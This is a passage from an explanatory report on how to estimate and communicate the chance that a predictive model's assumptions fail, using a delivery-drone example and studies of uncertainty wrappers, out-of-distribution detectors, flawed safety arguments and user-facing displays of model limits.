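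A system can also make it easier to choose which answers to override. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives a formula for how accurate a person would be if they accepted an AI's answer only when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. For someone who is right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 75% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.6 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones would raise accuracy to 76%. An AI that is right only 65% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.9 would raise it to 82%. The formula assumes that the person knows the best point at which to switch between their own answer and the AI's, but in an experiment with 110 people, better separation did improve decisions.

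### Testing whether staff have private information

An organization can't find out whether its staff have useful private information just by comparing their accuracy with the system's. People may know something important and still make worse predictions overall, because they use the rest of the information badly. Alur and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem:

1. Find pairs of past cases with the same, or nearly the same, values for all the system's inputs.
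2. Measure how well the experts' decisions matched the outcomes.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two experts' decisions, and measure the match again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and count how often the swapped decisions match the outcomes at least as well as the real ones.

If the experts have no relevant information beyond the system's inputs, swapping their decisions between cases with identical inputs should make no difference on average. Suppose a hospital finds ten pairs of patients with identical records. In each pair, one patient was ill and the doctor treated only one. If the doctor treated the ill patient in nine of the ten pairs, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

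Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about which emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding to admit. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions reflected information missing from the score. Replacing the doctors with the score would have discarded that information.

A positive result doesn't mean that staff should override the system whenever they disagree with it. The operator who found 20 real broken legs and 80 false ones could pass the test with enough cases. The organization would still need to find out which overrides help, or combine the two judgments statistically, as multicalibration does. Pairs that don't match exactly can also produce false positives. If one patient in each pair is slightly older and doctors treat older patients more readily, the test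 may come out positive because of age rather than private information.

The hardest part may be getting the outcomes. If an operator cancels a flight because of ice, nobody learns whether it would have arrived, and hotline staff seldom learn what an investigation would have found in a case they turned down. An organization can recover some of these missing outcomes by checking a random sample of the cases that staff reject, where that is safe. The drone company could send a few of its cancelled flights over an empty field with a dummy parcel.

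The system could also ask operators to note anything unusual before every flight, including the ones they launch. If flights with "ice on the wings" in the notes keep failing, the engineers will know which factor to add to the model.

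## Estimating the chance that the model does not apply

Adding an ice variable would improve the drone's estimates, but the software would still leave out other factors, including some nobody has noticed. The company can partly allow for these factors without identifying them if it can estimate how often the software's assumptions fail. Catastrophic risk researchers and machine learning engineers have both proposed ways to do this.

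### When one argument in a thousand is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure rests on an argument that may contain a mistake, so it is only the probability given that the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

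P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

This is the formula that turned the drone's conditional estimate into an unconditional one, with a catastrophe in place of a successful flight.

Suppose one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if this argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

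The same flaw rate barely affects everyday probabilities. If the drone reports 95% and its assumptions fail once in a thousand flights, the overall chance of success is still at least 94.9%. Leaving out ice matters for the drone because ice occurs on far more than one flight in a thousand.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to argue that one in a thousand is, if anything, optimistic. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated a rate of 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. But some retractions are for misconduct, and biomedical papers may be a poor guide to safety reports in physics.

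An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a contribution from lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed either of these unmodeled factors.

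### How dangerous is a flawed argument?

The formula's result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that this is usually the hardest term to estimate. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
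|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | About 1 in a million |
| Certain | About 1 in a thousand |

A flaw in an argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. A 1999 analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven, New York, would convert the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the limit at one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

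Ord and colleagues reply that a reader who wants to assume a very low P(X | not A) needs a reason. They apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They see no basis for assuming a chance that low without further argument.

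That reply shows that the reported figure can't be the whole risk, but it doesn't establish the total. The value of one in a thousand used for P(X | not A) is an illustration, and someone who thinks the background risk is much lower will get a much smaller correction. The disagreement is then about how likely disaster would be if nobody had made the safety argument.

A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In their 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, Giddings and Mangano give three arguments: any black holes should evaporate; they should keep an electric charge that makes natural collisions a good test of their safety; and even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that still exist. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be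 one in a million. They probably aren't fully independent, since they rely on some of the same physics.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has spoken of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure applies only if the argument behind it is right. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the argument is flawed would add far more to the total risk, unless disaster were almost impossible even with a flawed argument.

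### Three layers of uncertainty

Engineers who build traffic-sign readers deal with much more frequent failures, so they can measure some of these terms. In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, Kläs (2018) describes an "onion" model that sorts the causes of a wrong answer into three layers.

| Layer | Source of the error | Traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|
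| Model fit | Limits of the trained model itself | It confuses two similar signs in a clear picture |
| Input quality | Poor data in a particular case | Rain or a dirty lens obscures the sign |
| Scope compliance | Use outside the intended setting | A model tested on German signs meets American ones |

The model can end up being used outside its scope even if the car never leaves Germany, because traffic signs change. In 2017 alone, the country introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 of them.

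The boundaries between the layers depend on what the engineers tested. Rain is a problem of input quality if some of the test pictures showed rain, because the engineers can then measure how much it increases the error rate. If none did, rain is a problem of scope, the outer layer. Ice is in the same layer for a drone with no icy flights in its data.

### Inside an uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software that treats a model as a black box and estimates the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Kläs gives a good reason for keeping this estimate separate, which is that training may lead the model to discard information that is useful only for the estimate. For example, the resolution of a picture doesn't help to identify the sign in it, but low resolution makes a wrong answer more likely.

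Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the components, which work as follows:

1. The quality model measures conditions that affect the input, for example with a rain sensor.
2. The quality impact model sorts cases by those conditions, using a decision tree with questions such as "Is it raining?" and "Is the object more than 15 metres away?" Each final branch has an error rate from test cases.
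3. The scope model collects facts about the setting, such as the car's GPS position.
4. The scope compliance model uses those facts to estimate the probability that the case is out of scope. It can check fixed limits or compare the case with the development data.
5. The wrapper combines the error rate from step 2 with the probability from step 4.

The error rate in each branch is a deliberately high estimate. If the model got 10 of 200 test pictures wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. At 99% confidence, the wrapper would use an upper limit of about 10%.

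A decision tree sorts cases into branches, so its estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried smoother methods on simulated street scenes. The best of them had a slightly better Brier score than the decision tree (0.119 against 0.122), but it was much more overconfident. The experiment tested only the input-quality part of the wrapper.

A wrapper can use variables that the original model lacks. The drone company could add an ice sensor to a wrapper without rebuilding the flight software, but someone would first have to identify ice as a possible problem. A German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, available since January 2024, uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. The institute helped write the specification and developed the wrappers.

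### A limit on the chance of failure

The out-of-scope probability, p_out, is the chance that the present case lies outside the estimate's scope. The overall chance of failure is

P(failure) = P(failure | in scope) · (1 − p_out) + P(failure | out of scope) · p_out

The second failure rate is the counterpart of P(X | not A), and testing can't supply it, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, therefore assume the worst and set it to 1:

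P(failure) ≤ P(failure | in scope) · (1 − p_out) + p_out

If the drone fails on 5% of in-scope flights and p_out is 10%, its overall failure rate is at most 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10, or 14.5%, which assumes that every out-of-scope flight fails. If every out-of-scope flight succeeds, the rate is 4.5%. The gap between the best and worst cases always equals p_out.

| Failure rate in scope | Limit if p_out is 1% | Limit if p_out is 10% | Limit if p_out is 20% |
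|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 24.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% | 20.1% |

When p_out is 10% or more, making the drone fifty times as reliable in scope lowers the limit by less than a third. The limit is also cautious, because it counts every icy flight as a failure. In the running example, where 20% of flights meet ice, the limit is 24%, but the actual failure rate is 20% because one icy flight in five arrives.

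The worst-case assumption is much less useful for catastrophes. If one safety argument in a thousand is flawed, the assumption raises a reported risk of one in a billion to an upper bound of about one in a thousand, which would rule out almost any experiment.

Kläs and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car that has to recognise stop signs in Germany and is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. If the chance of being out of scope (p_out) is zero, engineers could show that the car meets this requirement at 99.99% confidence if the system missed fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test pictures. If p_out is 0.05%, it uses up a quarter of the 0.2% allowance, so the failure rate in scope has to be below about 0.15%.

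If half of the out-of-scope cases occur abroad and a GPS check detects 99% of those, the probability of an undetected out-of-scope case falls to about 0.025%. The allowed failure rate in scope then rises to about 0.175%.

Even the failure rate in scope depends on an assumption about the test data. If 0.1% of the pictures have the wrong label, some misses may go uncounted. Kläs and colleagues assume that every mislabeled picture is an uncounted miss. With p_out set back to zero, the system would then have to miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

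### Where does p_out come from?

The 0.05% in the stop-sign example is an invented figure. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating p_out from records of where similar cars have driven, how often signs change, and the judgment of experts, who should make pessimistic estimates. They say statistics alone are usually not enough. Their p_out also rises with time since testing, because roads and signs change.

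Two tests of wrappers on realistic data omitted p_out. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used pictures of German traffic signs with simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects. A majority vote over successive pictures of the same sign cut the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. For about two thirds of cases, the wrapper put the chance of error at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. But every picture was in scope, so the researchers didn't build a scope model. If 1% of signs were out of scope, that 0.72% limit would rise to about 1.7%.

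The medical test used blood samples from 100 healthy donors. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) put wrappers around neural networks that identify types of white blood cell and used the results to give a range for each type's share of the sample. For natural killer cells, the best version improved on a basic wrapper's Brier score, from 0.0051 to 0.0043. The ranges usually contained the true share, though some were too narrow, possibly because cells from the same person aren't independent.

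Jöckel and colleagues didn't build a scope model either, because all their samples came from the intended setting. They suggest that such a model could use the patient's age and gender or the usual range of the measurements. It would matter in practice because a sample from someone with leukaemia might look quite unlike any from the healthy donors.

Both studies are good evidence that wrappers can estimate errors within a known scope, but they provide no evidence on whether p_out can be estimated accurately.

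### Measuring the distance from the training data

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, come closer to measuring the chance that the model does not apply. Their method extends SafeML, a monitor that compares recent inputs with the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the drone's training flights were under 10 kilometres but only 30% of its recent flights were, the distance is at least 0.3.

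SafeML originally gave a yes-or-no answer, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) notes that it had no systematic rule for how large a distance from the training data was too large. Farhad and colleagues instead turned the distance into an expected error rate. They added artificial fog and frost to pictures of traffic signs, grouped the pictures into batches of 50, and fitted a curve to predict the classifier's error rate on a batch from that batch's distance.

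They then rejected new batches with an expected error rate above 50%. These are the results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

| Defects in the new pictures | Batches rejected | Rejected wrongly | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Two kinds of blur | 13 | 5 | 0 |

The monitor still caught most bad batches when the defects were unfamiliar, but it rejected more good ones. The other five distance measures also produced more false rejections on blurred pictures than on those with frost or fog. The numbers are small, though. The monitor also needs 50 pictures, so it can't assess a single stop sign.

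The result differs from p_out, although the two can look alike. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, the same method gave batches of German traffic signs values of 0.00 to 0.11 and pictures of house numbers 0.88 to 1.00. In a person-detection example, ordinary pictures scored 0.01 to 0.15 and street scenes from another dataset scored 0.43 to 0.47, even though all of those street scenes counted as out of scope and their p_out was therefore 100%. The street-scene values are better read as expected error rates, and they depend on the new data following the same curve as the calibration data.

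### What scope monitors can't sense

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to recognise unfamiliar cases one at a time, and they can work well when those cases look different from familiar ones. *SignRAG* (2025) reports that distance from stored examples clearly separated the road signs a system covered from other images, such as advertisements.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier are basically flawed because they don't check whether a picture belongs to the intended scope. Some measure how far the picture's features lie from those in the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. A classifier can be unsure about a blurred cat that is in scope, and the solar farm in the landing example got a confident "tarmac" although it was out of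 scope.

One network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two were very similar.

In a stronger test, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage no real detector would have. It still couldn't fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar pictures, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Using only the most relevant features improved detection by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar picture worked worse for others, so engineers can't choose the best features without knowing which kind will turn up.

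The drone's case is harder still, because an icy flight can have exactly the same inputs as a dry one.

The next table shows why the catch rate (the share of out-of-scope cases that set off the alarm) matters so much. It assumes that 10% of flights are out of scope, that 5% of in-scope flights set off a false alarm, and that in-scope flights fail 5% of the time whether or not the alarm sounds.

| Detector's catch rate | p_out if there is no alarm | Limit on the chance of failure |
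|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 14.5% |

A detector that can't sense ice sounds its alarm equally often with and without ice, as in the last row, so the absence of an alarm doesn't make ice any less likely. Kläs and colleagues point out that engineers can measure the false-alarm rate on in-scope cases but can't measure the catch rate in the same way, because they have no representative out-of-scope cases. They recommend advanced detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to count them in a safety calculation. They make an exception for simple checks such as GPS, whose effect engineers can estimate.

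Other monitors rely on different measurements and so have different gaps.

| Monitor | What it needs | When it misses ice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | A sensor and a limit chosen in advance | Ice forms at a temperature within the limits |
| Distance from past inputs | Inputs that change when the scope changes | Charge, distance and payload look normal |
| Comparison with the model's predictions | Measurements during the flight | The drone hasn't taken off yet |
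| Record of outcomes | Enough flights with known results | It is the first icy day of the season |

The third row includes the surprise index that Conlon and colleagues used on a ground robot. An earlier paper, *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), used a test of the same kind to decide when an agent making a simulated delivery should reassess its chances.

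### Checking stated assumptions

Engineers can also list the assumptions behind an estimate and monitor each one. Israelsen and colleagues describe an existing approach, assumption-alignment tracking, that does this with yes-or-no checks. For the drone, the checks might be whether the temperature is above 5 °C, whether the motors passed their last inspection and whether the map is less than a month old.

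Such a list also gives a rough value for p_out. If there are 20 assumptions and each fails on 0.5% of flights, at least one fails on at most 10% of flights (20 × 0.5%). This limit holds even if cold weather makes several fail together, but it doesn't account for unlisted assumptions.

Some systems can add to the list as they work. *iAm.md* (2026) describes a robot whose software turns its self-assessment into checks that it can run, and revises them when an attempt exposes an unsupported assumption. The software keeps the checks it learned from failures and reuses them for later requests. With a document describing the robot's configuration, the system completed a task in 50 minutes and succeeded in 4 of 10 grasps. Without the document, it failed all 19 grasps and hadn't finished after 110 minutes. This comparison tests the effect of the document, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed.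 Learning from failures is also more suitable when a failure is minor, such as a dropped cup, than when it is serious, such as a drone crash.

### The estimate of p_out can be wrong too

Every way of estimating p_out depends on its own assumptions. Records of past journeys may not reflect next year's routes, and a list of assumptions may be incomplete. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument, which could also be flawed.

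Suppose the company puts p_out at 10% but thinks there is a 20% chance that this estimate is unsound. If it again assumes the worst, that p_out is 100% when the estimate is unsound, then p_out could be as high as 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 100%, or 28%. The upper limit on the chance of failure then rises from 14.5% to 31.6%. If the company has the same doubt about the 28%, the limit rises to 45%. Repeating this step pushes the limit towards 100%, which is useless because no flight's chance of failure can exceed 100%.

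Doubt changes the result less when the fallback is milder. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper, supposing a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the reported one in a billion at face value. The other 10% still raises the overall probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. The result stays stable because their fallback is the original report, whereas the drone company's fallback was certain failure. Probability theory doesn't determine which fallback to use, so somebody has to choose one.

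### Widening estimates from past error

A record of past errors can replace some of this guesswork. Suppose the company has opened 20 new routes, and each time its software gave a 90% range for average battery use. Only 14 of the ranges, or 70%, contained the actual result. If the errors follow a normal curve, the company would need to make its ranges about 1.6 times as wide for them to contain 90% of results.

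This correction includes the average effect of factors nobody modeled, because those factors contributed to the past errors. It works best if the company counts new routes rather than flights on familiar ones, since its assumptions are most likely to fail on new routes. But with only 20 routes, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The correction also can't account for a surprise much larger than any in the record, and it widens every range equally, whether or not there is ice.

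The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lowers the probability it assigns to a range instead of widening the range. Its 2013 report, *Climate Change 2013: The Physical Science Basis*, took the 5–95% range of warming across a set of climate models. That range would have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the spread of the models captured all the uncertainty. To allow for additional uncertainties and differing confidence in the models, the report called the range only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%.

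In the highest-emissions scenario, for example, the likely range of warming by the end of the century was 2.6 to 4.8 °C. If "likely" means exactly 66% and the errors follow a normal curve, a true 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide, or roughly 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The downgrade is an expert judgment, so it can allow for omissions that all the models share, but nobody can check it against a long record of similar forecasts.

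The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance document NUREG-1855, first published in 2009, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's numbers and structure from "completeness uncertainty", which concerns risks that the analysis leaves out. When analysts know that a risk is missing, such as fires or earthquakes in an analysis that covers only equipment failures, they can extend the model, use a simple, pessimistic calculation to show that the missing risk is small, or restrict the decision so that the omission doesn't affect it.

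Analysts can't calculate the size of a risk that nobody has thought of, so regulators rely on safety margins, continued monitoring and several independent layers of protection. The drone company could treat ice as a known omission and ground the fleet in freezing weather until it has a sensor. To protect against risks it hasn't thought of, it could carry spare battery charge, fit parachutes and avoid flying over crowds.

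## Showing what an estimate covers

The drone company now knows that its software doesn't account for ice, but the operator who reads "95%" before a launch may not know this. The company could tell them in several ways, which differ in how much attention they require and which omissions they can reveal.

| Method | What the drone's operator might see | Cost to the reader | Omissions it can reveal |
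|---|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | "Used: charge, distance, payload. Not used: ice" | A few seconds, plus working out what matters today | Anything the reader notices is absent from the first list |
| Conditional sentence | "95% if there is no ice" | One short sentence and a check | Only the condition it names |
| Separate rating of the model | "Chance of arrival 95%, trust in the model low" | A second figure to interpret | Anything that affects the rating, but not which factor it is |
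| Warning | "Unusual flight: the estimate may not apply" | Nothing until it appears, then an interruption | Only changes in something the system measures |
| Documentation | A description of the test flights | Minutes or hours, usually away from the launch screen | Anything the designers knew about when they wrote it |

Designers know exactly which inputs their software uses, so they can make the "used" half of an input list complete. An operator who sees ice can then notice that ice isn't listed there, even if the designers never thought of ice. The "not used" half can include only omissions that someone has already recognised.

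*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that users wanted to know about a model's inputs, its specifications and its creators' assumptions. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites some research in which showing people the input features helped them understand a model.

Documentation has room for much more detail. A model card, for example, describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. But *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) reports that GPT-4's runs to over 60 pages, and suggests that lighter notices within the interface may suit casual users better. A model card also can't show the operator whether there is ice on a given morning.

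### The house-price experiment

Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of listing a model's missing inputs. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict what houses in an unnamed town had sold for. For each house, participants saw eight features and a statistical model's predicted price, with no confidence figure. The researchers had withheld three of the features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's material and finish. That cut the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%.

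Participants priced 12 practice houses, learning the real price after each one, and then 12 more without feedback. The missing features would have raised the model's price for half of the houses and lowered it for the other half, so nobody could succeed by always guessing higher than the model.

One group got no prompt about the missing features. A second group saw a prompt once, before the practice houses, naming the three features the model lacked. A third group also saw a reminder beside every house, with the three features highlighted in yellow and a suggestion to take them into account.

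The reminders changed how people combined the information. A formula based on the model's price and the three missing features predicted people's answers with nearly half the squared error in the group with reminders compared with the group without them. This change came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time browsing houses for sale. Without reminders, they seem to have relied more on their own reading of the features. One of them, who had seen only the initial prompt, said the model's predictions "did not help" because they were missing information.

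An experienced participant who did get reminders described a better method, which was to assume that the model's price was for a house with average bathrooms and finish, then adjust it for how the actual house differed. This is roughly how to correct an estimate for an omitted factor.

All three groups beat the model, but the differences between them were modest.

| Group | How much closer people came to the real price than the model did, on average |
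|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| Initial prompt only | $15,560 |
| Initial prompt and reminders | $20,226 |

Neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy over no prompt. Among the less experienced participants, the initial prompt alone increased error. Holstein and colleagues suggest that this prompt may have lowered people's trust in the model generally, whereas constant reminders helped them limit their doubts to the three missing features. But the increase in error only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis treated each person's 12 predictions as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

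The experiment was a hard test for reminders because people had already learned most of what the reminders could add by practicing on earlier houses. Even the group with no prompt learned to use the bathrooms and the material rating. Participants also had only eight features to check, with the missing values in plain view. A hotline worker may have hundreds of features and rarely gets feedback, and a drone operator has to go and look for ice. Reminders might help more in those settings, but that needs testing.

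The prompt also gave equal emphasis to three omitted factors that differed greatly in importance. Adding the material rating to the model would have raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and adding bathrooms would have raised it by another 4.6. Heating would have added only 0.8, because the model's other inputs already carried most of the same information. Someone who adjusted for heating just because the prompt mentioned it could therefore count its effect twice. Less experienced people who saw a prompt tried to use heating during practice but had stopped by the test.

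### Where to find what is missing

A statement of limits seems to work better if it also directs people to the missing information. The evidence for this comes from explanations of AI decisions rather than confidence figures. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about charts that explained a credit model's score. When a chart lacked the information needed to answer a question, people rarely said so. Instead, they invented ways to read an answer from the chart, such as assuming that the steepest curve belonged to the most important factor.

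The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people and two types of chart. One type showed how much each factor had contributed to the score, and the other showed how the score would change if one factor changed. Some people got only a chart and a brief note about what it showed. Others could also question a chatbot, which either only explained why the chart couldn't answer a question or also provided a chart that could. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised as such.

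| Help before the test | Contribution chart | Change chart |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explained the limit | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also provided the missing information | 66% | 61% |

People who used the full chatbot also got more of the answerable questions right, so they weren't just answering "cannot tell" more often. Their sessions averaged about 16 minutes, compared with 10 for people who had only the note.

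Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter. For the drone, this suggests mentioning ice, with a link to the icing forecast, when the operator is deciding whether to launch.

Another option is to describe how the system is likely to fail. For *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people to judge household robots on 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. Participants saw different combinations of success rates and failure descriptions, then watched a video of one attempt. Most rated the failure descriptions useful, but only the robot's estimated success rate for the requested task significantly improved their predictions of whether it would succeed.

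Even with that rate, people's predictions were right only 62% of the time. The robots succeeded on about 66% of attempts, so always predicting success would have done slightly better. The researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, which may have lowered the score. The main benefit of a failure description is that people can prepare for the failure, for example by standing ready to catch a vase the robot may drop, but the experiment couldn't show this.

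### Showing where a model tends to be wrong

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a display of an AI's strengths and weaknesses. They asked 272 people to use details such as age, education and type of work to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 10 practice decisions and 40 real ones, with feedback after each decision. The AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time.

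The researchers looked for the AI's weaknesses by training a second model to predict which of the AI's answers were wrong. The second model, which was right only 66% of the time, sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. The display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group beside its overall accuracy.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
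| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than the people without an AI. But the researchers collected that control group's data separately, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. The 2.5-point gain from the strengths-and-weaknesses display over the suggestion alone could be due to chance.

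The researchers chose cases where the displayed confidence or group accuracy was suitably low for about half of the AI's wrong answers and misleadingly high for the rest. The next table compares the odds of following the wrong advice for people who saw either figure with the odds for people who saw only the suggestion.

| Display | Figure suitably low | Figure misleadingly high |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence | 0.61 times the odds | 2.8 times the odds |
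| Accuracy for similar people | 0.55 times the odds | 1.9 times the odds |

The strengths-and-weaknesses display looks slightly better in both columns, but the differences between the displays aren't statistically significant. Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for unmodeled factors. The second model used the same inputs as the first, so a similar display for the drone would show the same accuracy for "similar flights" with or without ice on the wings. The display might make an operator more willing to launch despite the ice.

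### Putting the conditions on the screen

A display can show the conditions that affect a model's limits instead of describing the limits themselves. In Srivastava and Feigh's *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), 180 people played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should attempt to land. A simulated AI adviser was right 60% of the time and failed in specific weather conditions.

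Everyone saw charts of the planned landing. One group also saw the task context (the probe's position, the weather and the expected entry angle), another got a one-sentence explanation of the AI's recommendation, a third got both, and a fourth got neither. The explanation always supported the recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong.

People made the right final decision about 70% of the time with neither kind of help and about 80% with either or both. The differences between the kinds of help weren't significant. Srivastava and Feigh report that people who saw the context relied less on the AI when it was wrong and were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. Seeing the context also made the task slower and more mentally demanding.

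The context group also had to judge whether the conditions were risky before seeing the AI's recommendation, and this step may explain part of the benefit. Data for the context-only group and the group without help came from earlier experiments, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Still, showing the icing forecast beside the drone's 95% estimate seems sensible, because the forecast gives the operator information the estimate leaves out, rather than another justification for the estimate.

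Explanations may be a poor substitute for such information when cases are unfamiliar. In experiments on three tasks, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that interactive explanations made people think an AI was more useful but did little to improve performance, and may have reinforced their biases.

### Displays of machine self-confidence

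A separate rating of the model is harder to design than it looks. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes a proposal to report a machine's self-confidence as one number from −1 (no confidence) to 1 (complete confidence). The number is quick to read, but a low value doesn't show whether the task is hard, the planning is poor or the model is wrong.

Confidence estimates expressed in words have the same problem. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulated its task 100 times, and software turned the results into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Participants might read that "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Because the sentence includes no conditions, readers can't tell from it what the simulation left out.

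McGinley and Ahmed's *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* gives more detail on the delivery-truck study, in which simple verbal ratings of outcome assessment and solver quality raised participants' scores. Participants gained 1 point for a successful delivery, lost 1 for a capture and lost a quarter of a point for keeping the truck at home. With a chance of success p, dispatching the truck was worth 2p − 1 points on average, so it was the better choice whenever p was above 37.5%. The ratings didn't noticeably change how long people took to decide.

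But neither rating measured whether the truck's model was valid. McGinley and Ahmed proposed a follow-up study in which the operator of a lunar rover could open a chart of the simulated outcomes behind each rating. The chart would make the rating easier to understand, but its data would come from the same model as the rating.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a summary rating could use the worst of their five factor scores. This would prevent a good score from hiding a bad one, but only among factors the software can compute. If the drone's outcome assessment is 0.9, its solver quality is 1 and nobody has assessed its model, the worst available score is 0.9. The display should therefore include "model: not assessed".

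### What official guidance recommends

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, cites earlier work on how showing people which data a system includes in its assessments can help them understand the system's limits and biases. It formally recommends research into which information helps in which tasks, how to display it, and whether people should get it during the work or before and after, but it does not make showing the data a design rule.

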